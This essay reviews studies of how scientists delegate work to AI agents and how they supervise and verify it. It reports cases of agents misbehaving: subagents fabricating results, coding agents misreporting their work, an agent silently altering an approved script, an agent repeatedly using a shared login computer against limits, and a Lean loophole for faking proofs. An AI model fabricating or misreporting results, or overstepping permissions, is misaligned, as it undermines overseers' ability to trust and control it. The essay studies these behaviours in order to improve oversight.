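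Results from earlier tools suggested that more control was better. For example, users preferred Cocoa, which lets people plan and carry out tasks with an agent in a shared document, to an ordinary chat window. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much control researchers need at this stage, using a system that develops an idea into a research proposal. Each of the 54 participants, who were researchers from the sciences, engineering, social sciences and humanities, used one of three versions.

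| Control | What the researcher could do | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Supply keywords and customise the initial ideas | Chose the literature, then wrote, evaluated and improved the proposal |
| Medium | Also choose the focus of the literature and adjust sections by prompting | Filled in the details, with little room for fine edits |
| Intensive | Also edit the text directly, respond to the agents' evaluation and direct improvements | Helped with each revision |

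The low-control and intensive-control versions supported creativity in different ways and required different kinds of mental effort. Participants did not simply feel more creative as their control increased. Generating ideas felt easy, especially with low control, but the ideas varied in quality and participants engaged less deeply in developing the proposal. They reported putting more effort into verifying the ideas and making sense of the system.

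How much control participants had didn't determine who they saw as the proposal's owner. Those who classified their proposal as human work saw the human as the main contributor whichever version they had used, and those who classified it as AI work gave the AI the main credit. Those who called it co-created divided the credit in more varied ways. The interviews suggest that their answers depended on how much weight they gave to the original idea, the work of developing it, and who seemed to be in charge.

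About 18 people used each version, and the results on creativity, effort and ownership are self-reported. The experiment therefore shows how different levels of control felt to participants, but not which level produces better research.

In one project, researchers delegated the search for ideas to an AI but kept the choice of which ones mattered. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found that similar calculations appeared in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz, a physicist, worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

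That choice may be harder to keep than it seems if the AI's suggestions are all alike. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warns that scientists who use AI for ideas could end up working on the same popular topics (reported in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). A Google study that surveyed more than 600 scientists found a tilt towards safer questions, which hints at this problem (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). Liao, the lead author of the OpenAI study, says that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

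### Literature

Scientists readily delegate searching and summarising, but many still check the answers against the original papers. Several of Ai2's participants did so because they worried that confident answers might contain subtle errors. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), a study of blind, low-vision and sighted scientists, one participant checked a paper's figures himself after suspecting that the AI had misdescribed a test setup. He couldn't check everything, so he treated a single known omission as "a one strike thing". Others were frustrated when they couldn't tell the paper's own findings from the AI's interpretation of them.

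Opening the cited paper is a good way to catch the unsupported claims that Lotz and Wenzel describe, but it doesn't reveal papers the agent left out. That is why Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis*, built a tool that has agents check claims while the researcher does the writing. The researcher marks a claim in a draft. The agents break the claim into smaller questions, search papers the researcher has chosen, and sort the evidence into supporting, sceptical and contradicting. Eight researchers aged 23 to 31, from fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing, used the tool for a week on reviews they were already writing. They checked 105 claims and then discussed the experience in two workshop groups of four.

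The scientists firmly rejected the idea of AI as an author or co-author, because they felt it would reduce their control and narrow their thinking. But they tolerated mistakes in exploratory work. Most considered 70–80% accuracy acceptable for building a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting papers into categories. They could try several schemes with little effort and discard the bad ones, which helped them think.

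This tolerance makes sense when the researcher checks every scheme before using it. It would be much riskier if the agent classified hundreds of papers unsupervised with a flawed scheme. The rejection of AI authorship is also weaker evidence than it appears. The designers meant to preserve researchers' intellectual ownership, so participants were comparing AI authorship with a tool made for people who don't want it.

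### Study design and physical experiments

These studies cover how scientists use literature more than how they design studies, but they also explain why scientists still do many physical experiments themselves. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or in the field. One was a neuroscientist who implants sensors in rodents' brains, where the consequences of an AI mistake would be too serious. Other barriers were laboratory and field conditions that make AI hard to use, and practical knowledge that experienced people can't easily write down.

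The rule of delegating execution fails here because execution is the risky part, and a researcher can't undo a bad operation the way they could discard a bad taxonomy. Similar concerns apply when an agent automates part of a lab protocol. Ai2 cites temperature limits and toxic materials as cases where the researcher needs confidence that the system will stay within physical constraints.

Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI speeds up idea generation and computation while the experiments scientists keep for themselves take as long as before, those experiments will hold up more projects. Scientists will then have to judge which ideas to test.

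### Code

Scientists hand over coding more readily than most other work. In the survey that accompanied the OpenAI study, 251 scientists estimated that research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts may be even worse at it.

The savings also depend on how carefully researchers check the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each account described one task the researcher had given to an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. Of the accounts that the team could classify by task, 76% involved data handling, visualisation, debugging, mathematical or scientific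 computing, or statistical analysis.

The most common check was running the code (52.8% of accounts), followed by inspecting its output, reading the code and looking at graphs. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The team counted only checks that respondents described explicitly, and treated phrases like "I tested it" as running the code, so some people may have done more checks than were counted.

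Running code shows whether it crashes, but not whether it calculates the right thing. A script that compares the wrong two columns of a spreadsheet will still run and may draw a convincing graph.

Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the checking methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves for the task they described, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more, but both groups used similar checks.

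These accounts date from July and August 2025, before most scientists had begun to use agents. An agent can run its own code and fix the errors it finds, so scientists' most common check in 2025 is one that an agent can now do alone. If scientists don't replace that check with another, they may check less than before, although the code they receive will contain fewer obvious faults.

### From writing code to verifying it

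Barnes (2026) argues in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that verification may be replacing coding as the slowest part of a project. An agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a researcher may need days or weeks to be convinced it is correct.

Barnes, an astronomer, gives the example of a project in which a script in step 2 produces a data file that step 8 uses. The researcher verifies both steps, but an agent later changes the script without telling anyone, leaving the result in step 8 out of date. Checking each piece of work once isn't enough here, because the agent can alter something the researcher has already approved.

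Barnes recommends keeping the agent in an isolated environment, tracking when files change, and writing automated tests. The researcher can check the tests by deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and seeing whether a test fails. If every test still passes, the tests probably aren't checking that part of the code. These methods help show that a result is reproducible, but Barnes says they don't establish whether it accurately describes nature.

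A study at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility near Hamburg, shows how checking can also shift from one person to another. Visiting scientists collect enormous datasets there and often need staff to help analyse them. In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a focus group and a review of 224 documents to design an agent that would help. Users and staff most wanted it to answer technical questions about the facility's software, plot complex data, and make code run efficiently on the facility's computers.

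Twelve members of the data analysis group evaluated a first prototype in March 2026. The prototype wrote a program to load a dataset and draw a graph, but the program wouldn't run in full because it called functions in the facility's software library incorrectly. Unlike many coding agents, the prototype couldn't test or repair its own code, so this result is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The researchers concluded that the next version needed automatic checks, better access to relevant documentation, and human approval before code ran on the shared computers.

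Staff also worried that an agent might increase their workload if visitors started asking them to fix AI-written code. The study didn't measure whether this happened.

Other surveys support the idea that verification takes time. In the OpenAI survey, about 45% said that having to check or correct the AI's answers limited its value, and Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists spent substantial time verifying output. But none of these studies timed the same researchers before and after they adopted agents. The accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected also suggest that many people check quite lightly, and for them verification would not be a bottleneck.

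### Analysis and interpretation

Data analysis is the largest category in Anthropic's research sessions, and people check it differently from code. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier study of 22 professional data analysts who checked analyses done by AI. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, then checked whether the results made sense if something looked wrong. A wrong result that looks plausible might therefore never prompt the second check.

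Scientists seem more reluctant to delegate interpreting results. Barnes thinks nobody can yet fully outsource this for cutting-edge results, and notes that even projects in which agents write whole papers rely on people to evaluate them. Ai2 worked with researchers at Providence, a US health system, on AutoDiscovery, a tool that searches data for surprising patterns. Some of the tool's hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts added context.

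Analysis and interpretation overlap. The Providence researchers improved the tool by bringing their knowledge into the process, so their interpretation influenced which analyses it ran next. A researcher who applies judgement only to the final result gives up that influence.

### Writing

Writing accounted for 27% of the average scientist's messages in the OpenAI study, but scientists disagree about which parts of it involve judgement. In the meta-analysis workshops, participants discussed a feature that would write a sentence for a review whenever the user dragged a paper into the text. One participant liked its efficiency, but another objected strongly: "If AI writes the connecting sentences, I lose the logical flow." This participant was happy to let the software insert the citation but wanted to choose the verbs.

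Cheng and colleagues distinguish functional automation, such as formatting and linking, from epistemic automation, in which the AI supplies the reasoning. The distinction matters even when choosing the verb in a citation, which can look like polishing, because "Smith proved" implies stronger evidence than "Smith suggested."

The anthropologist in Ai2's interviews thought writing descriptions of methods was routine enough to automate. That may be reasonable when a person did the work and can spot an error. It is riskier when the agent also did the analysis, because coding agents sometimes misreport their own work, as Tang and colleagues found. The researcher would then need to check the description against the code and files.

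Some of Ai2's participants welcomed AI comments on their own drafts but worried about confidentiality and fairness in using it to review other people's unpublished work. Still, according to 许, more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban this in peer review.

Scientists remain responsible for the text in any case. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. On this view, scientists must oversee their agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work. Disclosure seems to be rare in practice. The ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but that few authors declare it.

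### Where execution hides judgement

The rule works best when the researcher can specify the task completely and check the result easily. Formatting references is a good example. Making a program run faster is another, as long as the researcher can confirm that the output hasn't changed.

It most often misleads in data cleaning. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to clean the data from a trial in which 100 patients took a drug and 100 took a placebo. In the drug group, 60 patients improved and 20 quit before the final measurement. In the placebo group, 50 improved and nobody quit.

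- If the agent deletes incomplete records, 60 of the remaining 80 drug patients improved, or 75%. The drug appears to beat the placebo by 25 percentage points.
- If the agent counts those who quit as not having improved, the figure is 60 of 100, and the advantage is only 10 points.

Each option takes about one line of code, and neither produces an error message. The right choice depends on why the patients quit and what the researcher wants to know. If a researcher delegates "cleaning" and plans to apply their judgement to the results, the agent may already have made the most important decision. The agents that Gao and Xiao tested made a similar choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares.

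In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a policy research team describes keeping these decisions while delegating much of the labour. The team used to spend months writing data-cleaning scripts and guides for human annotators. With language models, it spends weeks or even days designing prompts and validating the output, but people still decide which data to include and how to check the results. For the drug trial, the equivalent would be deciding how to handle missing patients before the agent starts, and asking for a count of the records it removes.

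Handing work to an agent requires researchers to know what they want, and they often don't at the start. At European XFEL, visiting scientists sometimes struggled to define the goals of their analysis, and staff had to infer them. An agent in the staff's position would have to ask or guess.

Some researchers also learn what to ask by doing the routine work themselves. Aiken (2026) argues that scientists who hand over literature reviews, data collection and analysis risk losing the familiarity with their material that they need to generate hypotheses and interpret results. For example, someone who cleans clinical trial data by hand will notice that 20 patients dropped out, and may wonder whether side effects were the reason.

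An early-career biologist interviewed by Ai2 deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another participant questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. The interviews didn't test whether AI use weakens researchers' skills, but Ai2 thinks this depends on the person and the task. Automating a familiar procedure might simply save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it alone.

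## What do the records of whole projects show about human intervention?

A few teams have published accounts of entire projects, which show what people did after the agent started work. The projects below are in AI research and mathematics, and were run mostly by specialists, so their experience may not carry over to a scientist who is new to agents.

### Ten weeks of neural-network research

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition network. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time. In each, it proposed a change, edited the code or settings, trained the network, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. The paper lists nine human interventions.

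| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Wrote a brief with the question, constraints, budget and workflow |
| Phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| After phase 1 | Gave it access to the literature, allowed changes to the code, and asked it to ground its ideas in earlier work |
| Before phase 2 | Moved to a larger network and harder images, and told it to re-tune its settings |
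| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During phase 2 | Made it reread its whole research log each session and keep a summary |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold, novel ideas and listed five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet, a much larger set of images |
| End | Stopped the project |

The brief is delegation, because the agent hadn't started yet. The other eight are interventions.

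Safdar and Saadeldin call all nine strategic, meaning that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which idea to test, what code to write and how to interpret the result. No entry shows a person choosing a particular experiment. But "strategic" is an odd word for an instruction to stop checking a queue, and it understates the effect of the five example directions.

These directions were sparse attention, low-rank attention, a mix of local and global attention, linear attention, and "funnelling", which adds stages that compress the image further. Attention is the mechanism by which the network relates pieces of information to one another. The agent had tried a version of each direction by the eighth numbered experiment of phase 3. It kept only two changes in that phase, both of which used low-rank attention. The paper reports that the agent had never taken up sparse or linear attention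 on its own, which suggests that the list made a difference. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that it shaped the direction of the research. The agent still had to turn each suggestion into a working design, but people had made much of the decision about what to try.

An earlier intervention also changed what the agent tried. Late in phase 1, the agent ran 29 experiments that produced only six small improvements, and it didn't detect that it was stuck. After people gave it access to the literature and permission to change the code, the share of experiments that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. People introduced the access, the permission and a rewritten brief at the same time, so the record can't show which one mattered most.

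Later, the agent did notice a plateau and wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then it proposed another variation on the same design. A person reading the log could have told it to follow its own plan, but in this case the team ended the project.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of their importance. About 80% of the accuracy gained on the first set of images came from the agent's first experiment, while all of phase 3, with its novelty rule, added 0.26 percentage points.

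The list of interventions is also incomplete, although Safdar and Saadeldin call it complete. Elsewhere, they mention writing a script to stop the agent from training networks on a shared login computer, which it had tried twice. They also briefly removed the template for the agent's research log to save tokens, and its decisions got worse. During active phases, someone spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent. Over ten weeks this could add up to dozens of hours, and the list doesn't show what that person saw or decided to leave alone.

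### Three interventions and two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less guidance. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had an agent try to answer each one. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

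Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software running the agent, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable draft. They gave no advice specific to either question.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Some subagents made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all five cases that the researchers found. The original authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

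Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and given up too soon. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect falling accuracy, failed, and concluded that no method using the model's internal workings would do better than existing ones. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

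AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The two agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had required at least 48 hours of exploration before writing, but had allowed another AI agent to waive this requirement.

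A supervisor might have stepped in at hour five and told the first agent to test its other ideas, but nobody tried this, so we don't know whether it would have worked. Both projects were highly autonomous in the sense that people rarely intervened, yet neither produced a publishable paper, so a low number of interventions is a poor measure of success.

This result warrants caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had no option to report that they had found no answer worth publishing. Newer models may do better, though Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same problems when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent did, however, find more realistic data, and it used up its model budget in just over two days.

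### Why a proof checker allows long hands-off runs

In the same month, agents at Anthropic completed a far larger project with little human input. They formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting a known proof in a form that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days in August 2026 and proved the 29,511 theorems that the final result needed, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

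A small team started the run. People wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic gives two examples of instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the attempt. Peng wrote in one that a certain construction "sounds high priority" and asked the agents in the other to finish a particular theorem soon. Both are interventions if they changed what the agents did next, but neither included guidance on how to prove anything.

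The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously established results. The agents organised their work on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that links mathematical statements in a single tree (DAPLab, 2026).

Suppose an agent wants to prove statement A and sees that it would follow from B and C. The agent can write that argument, and Lean can check it, before B and C are proved. Other agents then work on B and C, perhaps by splitting them up further. Once both are proved, A is proved too.

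In this arrangement, mistakes waste time but don't produce false theorems. For example, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Without that second review, agents might have spent hours trying to prove it, but Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof. People could therefore rely on the result without watching the agents, as long as they knew that the goal matched what they meant and that the final check was sound.

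The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could not stop an agent from submitting its paper, even if they rejected it repeatedly. By contrast, a proof that fails Lean's check doesn't count.

The accuracy scores in the neural-network project fall in between. They let the agent judge each experiment without a person, but they are noisier than a proof. The agent kept some changes that improved accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000, and the team didn't repeat every successful experiment to rule out chance. The agent also couldn't tell from a score when to look for a different kind of idea.

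Proof checkers have limits too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between the logical definition of one Lean function and its compiled code. Anyone whose proof relies on the compiled code can use the mismatch to "prove" anything. The mismatch is not a bug in Lean's kernel, and the checks on the Fermat proof would have rejected this trick because they allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's team also recompiled everything outside Prove2Me, which checks each theorem separately, and ran two independent checking tools. The agents could run unattended partly because people planned a thorough check at the end.

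A correct proof can still be hard to use. By Claude's own assessment, the Fermat code isn't readable as mathematics, and about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files duplicate one in another file. The agents also had a published proof to follow, so their success doesn't show that agents can choose research questions or find new approaches unaided. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, praised the achievement but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But checkers can also help with new mathematics, and Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes new results while still working on them.

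The 11 days also do not include some important human work. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after people moved them to Prove2Me. That move may have been the most useful intervention, but it happened before the final run.

In October, the AI company Axiom Math completed an even larger formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that Axiom's engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" over 24 days. "Directed" could mean anything from assigning daily tasks to occasionally changing a priority.

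The project's website gives some idea of the human contribution. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 people, eight of them for mathematical work, and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The project also uncovered a problem in a published argument, which the finished proof avoids by a different route. Readers can compare the blueprint with the finished code to see where the plan changed. However, the list of names doesn't show who made the changes, and neither does Lean, which checks only whether each step is valid.

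### What an intervention log should contain

An intervention log is a dated record of what people did to change or stop an agent's work. A useful log connects each intervention to what the agent did before and after it. The published data from the neural-network project are detailed enough to reconstruct most of a log entry for the novelty rule.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| When did people step in? | Between phases 2 and 3 |
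| What had just happened? | The agent's last six experiments had failed |
| What did people change? | They required bold ideas and suggested five directions |
| What did the agent do next? | It tried all five by the eighth numbered experiment |
| What was the result? | Two accepted changes, both using low-rank attention, for a total gain of 0.26 points |
| What did the agent plan to do otherwise? | Unknown |

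The last question is almost impossible to answer later, but the supervisor could easily answer it at the time by asking the agent, before stepping in, for its next three planned experiments and saving the reply. If low-rank attention was already on the list, the intervention deserves less credit. The list would be useful evidence even though the agent might not have followed it, just as it promised to "pivot" and didn't.

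A log also needs the exact wording of instructions, since a summary could describe both "explore new designs" and "try low-rank attention" as "encouraged novelty". It should include changes to tools, permissions, budgets and deadlines, because these can redirect an agent without a message. It should also include failed runs and human decisions about which results to test further or publish. Time spent watching is harder to record, but a rough note such as "read the log for 40 minutes, changed nothing" would let readers tell a satisfied supervisor from an absent one.

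Even a perfect log of one project couldn't show what would have happened without an intervention. A single rerun wouldn't be enough to show this either, because agents can take different paths from the same starting point. The Fermat agents succeeded and the agents writing AI papers failed, but the projects differed in models, budgets, software and type of problem as well as supervision, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. Companies also have more reason to publicise successes than failures, so the published cases probably make long unattended runs look more reliable than they are. Measuring the effect of intervention requires experiments that vary how much people intervene while keeping the agent and the task the same.

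## How do expertise, trust and personal habit change how much people delegate?

With the same agent and the same task, one researcher may approve the plan and leave the agent to work, while another reads every line as it appears. This may depend partly on how well they know the subject, how much they trust the agent, what they are used to, and whether they want to do the work themselves. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, with some from students and other adults doing everyday tasks.

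### Experts get more work out of each message

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In just over half the sessions, people were writing, fixing or testing code. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

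This looks like the familiar rule of delegating execution and keeping judgement, though the percentages reflect the number of decisions, not their importance. In the earlier drug-trial example, deleting incomplete records might count as one execution decision among dozens.

The agent took about ten actions per user message on average. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when they left most of the planning to Claude.

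A typical message also set off more actions in sessions with experts (about 12) than in sessions with novices (about five). Much of this gap seems to come from the different work they were doing. When Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment.

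Experts' sessions were also more successful. Novices reached "verified success", the strictest measure, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. Most of the improvement in success was between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

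Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This is encouraging for scientists who know their field but have little software training, although Anthropic didn't publish separate success rates for research projects.

In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents at least weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The survey doesn't show how much either group delegated. Junior researchers may know less than professors about their field but more about the code and data they work with, and Anthropic tried to measure this second kind of expertise.

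### Why the link between expertise and success may be too strong

Nobody tested the users' knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the user's expertise from three signals:

- how precisely they framed their instructions
- what they asked Claude to verify
- whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

The expertise rating applied to the task at hand, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catching a case it got wrong.

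A model used the same text to judge whether the user had achieved their goal. Success counted as verified if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user saying that it worked.

Some behaviour can therefore raise the ratings for both expertise and success. Suppose two users ask for the same script and receive equally good code. One asks the agent to test it, and the tests pass. The other copies the script and leaves. The first user is rated as more expert because they asked for verification, and their session is rated as more successful because it contains evidence of success.

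The outcome of a session can also affect the expertise rating. When a session goes badly, the user may start sending vague requests, or the agent may repeatedly correct the user. The model might then rate them as a novice.

Adjusting for the type of task doesn't solve this, because both ratings still come from the same conversation. A better test would rate expertise from the first message alone, or from the user's earlier work, and ask independent experts to judge the finished product. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard.

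The abandoned sessions of experts and novices are also hard to compare, because the two groups were probably stuck on different problems. Anthropic notes that the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices'.

The link between expertise and the number of actions is more reliable, because software can count actions directly. But a detailed message may both make a user look expert and give the agent more to do. The analysis also didn't examine whether users who get more work out of each message still defer to the agent on judgement calls.

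### Professional developers kept close control in 2025

Experts may hand over larger pieces of work and still watch the agent closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found that many experienced developers supervised coding agents very closely. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience.

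Nine of the 13 developers were working on tasks within their expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The paper elsewhere lists one of these tasks as outside the developer's field. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and didn't always read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested what the program did. Two of them refused to let it install extra software. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

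The developers also gave the agent little to do at a time. Two had plans with more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. For the median developer, each message led to an average of 1.8 steps.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because the number of actions per message measures how much work someone hands over but not how carefully they check it. One step, such as adding a login page, can take a dozen actions, because the agent has to read files, edit them and run tests. An expert can start all of those actions with one message and still read every line of the result.

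The study is also old for this field. The developers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may reduce the need for line-by-line review. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code rose sharply during 2026. Only three people were in the group that reviewed less, so Huang and colleagues' study can't establish that unfamiliar work makes developers check less. It does show that experienced developers can use agents enthusiastically and still supervise them. The developers surveyed were active on AI-related projects, and none of them considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work.

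### People differ more than activities do

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about their recent work with coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The typical respondent had used agents for a year. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

53% of developers rated the agent's independence 4 or 5 for testing, compared with 34% for planning. But developers disagreed widely about every activity. For example, 13% let the agent work independently on planning, while 12% supervised it closely on testing.

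Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% | 22.7–32.7% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Everything else | 70.3% | not given |

The 2.1% covers only differences between activities that developers share, so the activity could still matter a great deal to individual developers. Suppose Ana gives her agent a 5 for testing and a 2 for planning, while Ben does the reverse. Both developers average 3.5, and so do both activities. All the variation then falls under "everything else", even though Ana and Ben each rate the two activities very differently. The survey shows that developers don't agree on which activities deserve more autonomy.

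The 27.6% is also hard to interpret. Some developers may supervise closely out of habit. Others may have strict employers or work with sensitive data, and some people tend to choose higher numbers in surveys. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task, partly because many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. This is plausible, but they didn't measure habit. Following the same developers as they changed jobs or tools would help separate habit from the other explanations.

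### Developers want agents to stop where things have gone wrong before

The developers in this survey mostly stepped in to keep the agent on the right task. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or change a file it shouldn't.

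Asked when an agent should pause and consult them, 65% of the survey's respondents said before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said when instructions are ambiguous.

Past problems with agents seem to influence these preferences. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Those who had corrected misunderstandings were also more likely to want a pause when instructions were ambiguous (66% against 40%). These are correlations between answers to the same survey, but they suggest that two people might want different checkpoints from the same agent because they have had different problems with it.

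### Careful reviewers still approve actions without a close look

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't necessarily review agents' actions as carefully. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, without close review. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance.

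Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the finished code. If an agent reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug, someone who reviews only the fix won't know.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval requests may get the least attention from people who delegate the most. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness seems unlikely to cause carelessness, so heavy users may hear about more incidents in ways that the adjustment missed.

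Approving an action quickly can be sensible, for instance if the developer has seen the same harmless command many times. Some developers may also watch the agent as it works and rely less on approvals, just as experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show whether a quick approval was an informed decision or an automatic click.

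Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 responses, 66% mentioned reliability, but 59% asked for at least one of three other properties: bounded agents work within set permissions (34%), observable agents let people see what they do and why (35%), and reversible agents let people undo or limit the damage (19%). None of these requires the agent to make fewer mistakes. A researcher might let a mediocre agent reorganise a dataset overnight if it can touch only a copy and records every change.

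### What calibrated trust means

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is what someone actually does.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

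Lee and See described two other ways trust can fail to match a system's abilities. Suppose an agent draws graphs correctly 95% of the time but chooses a suitable statistical model only 50% of the time.

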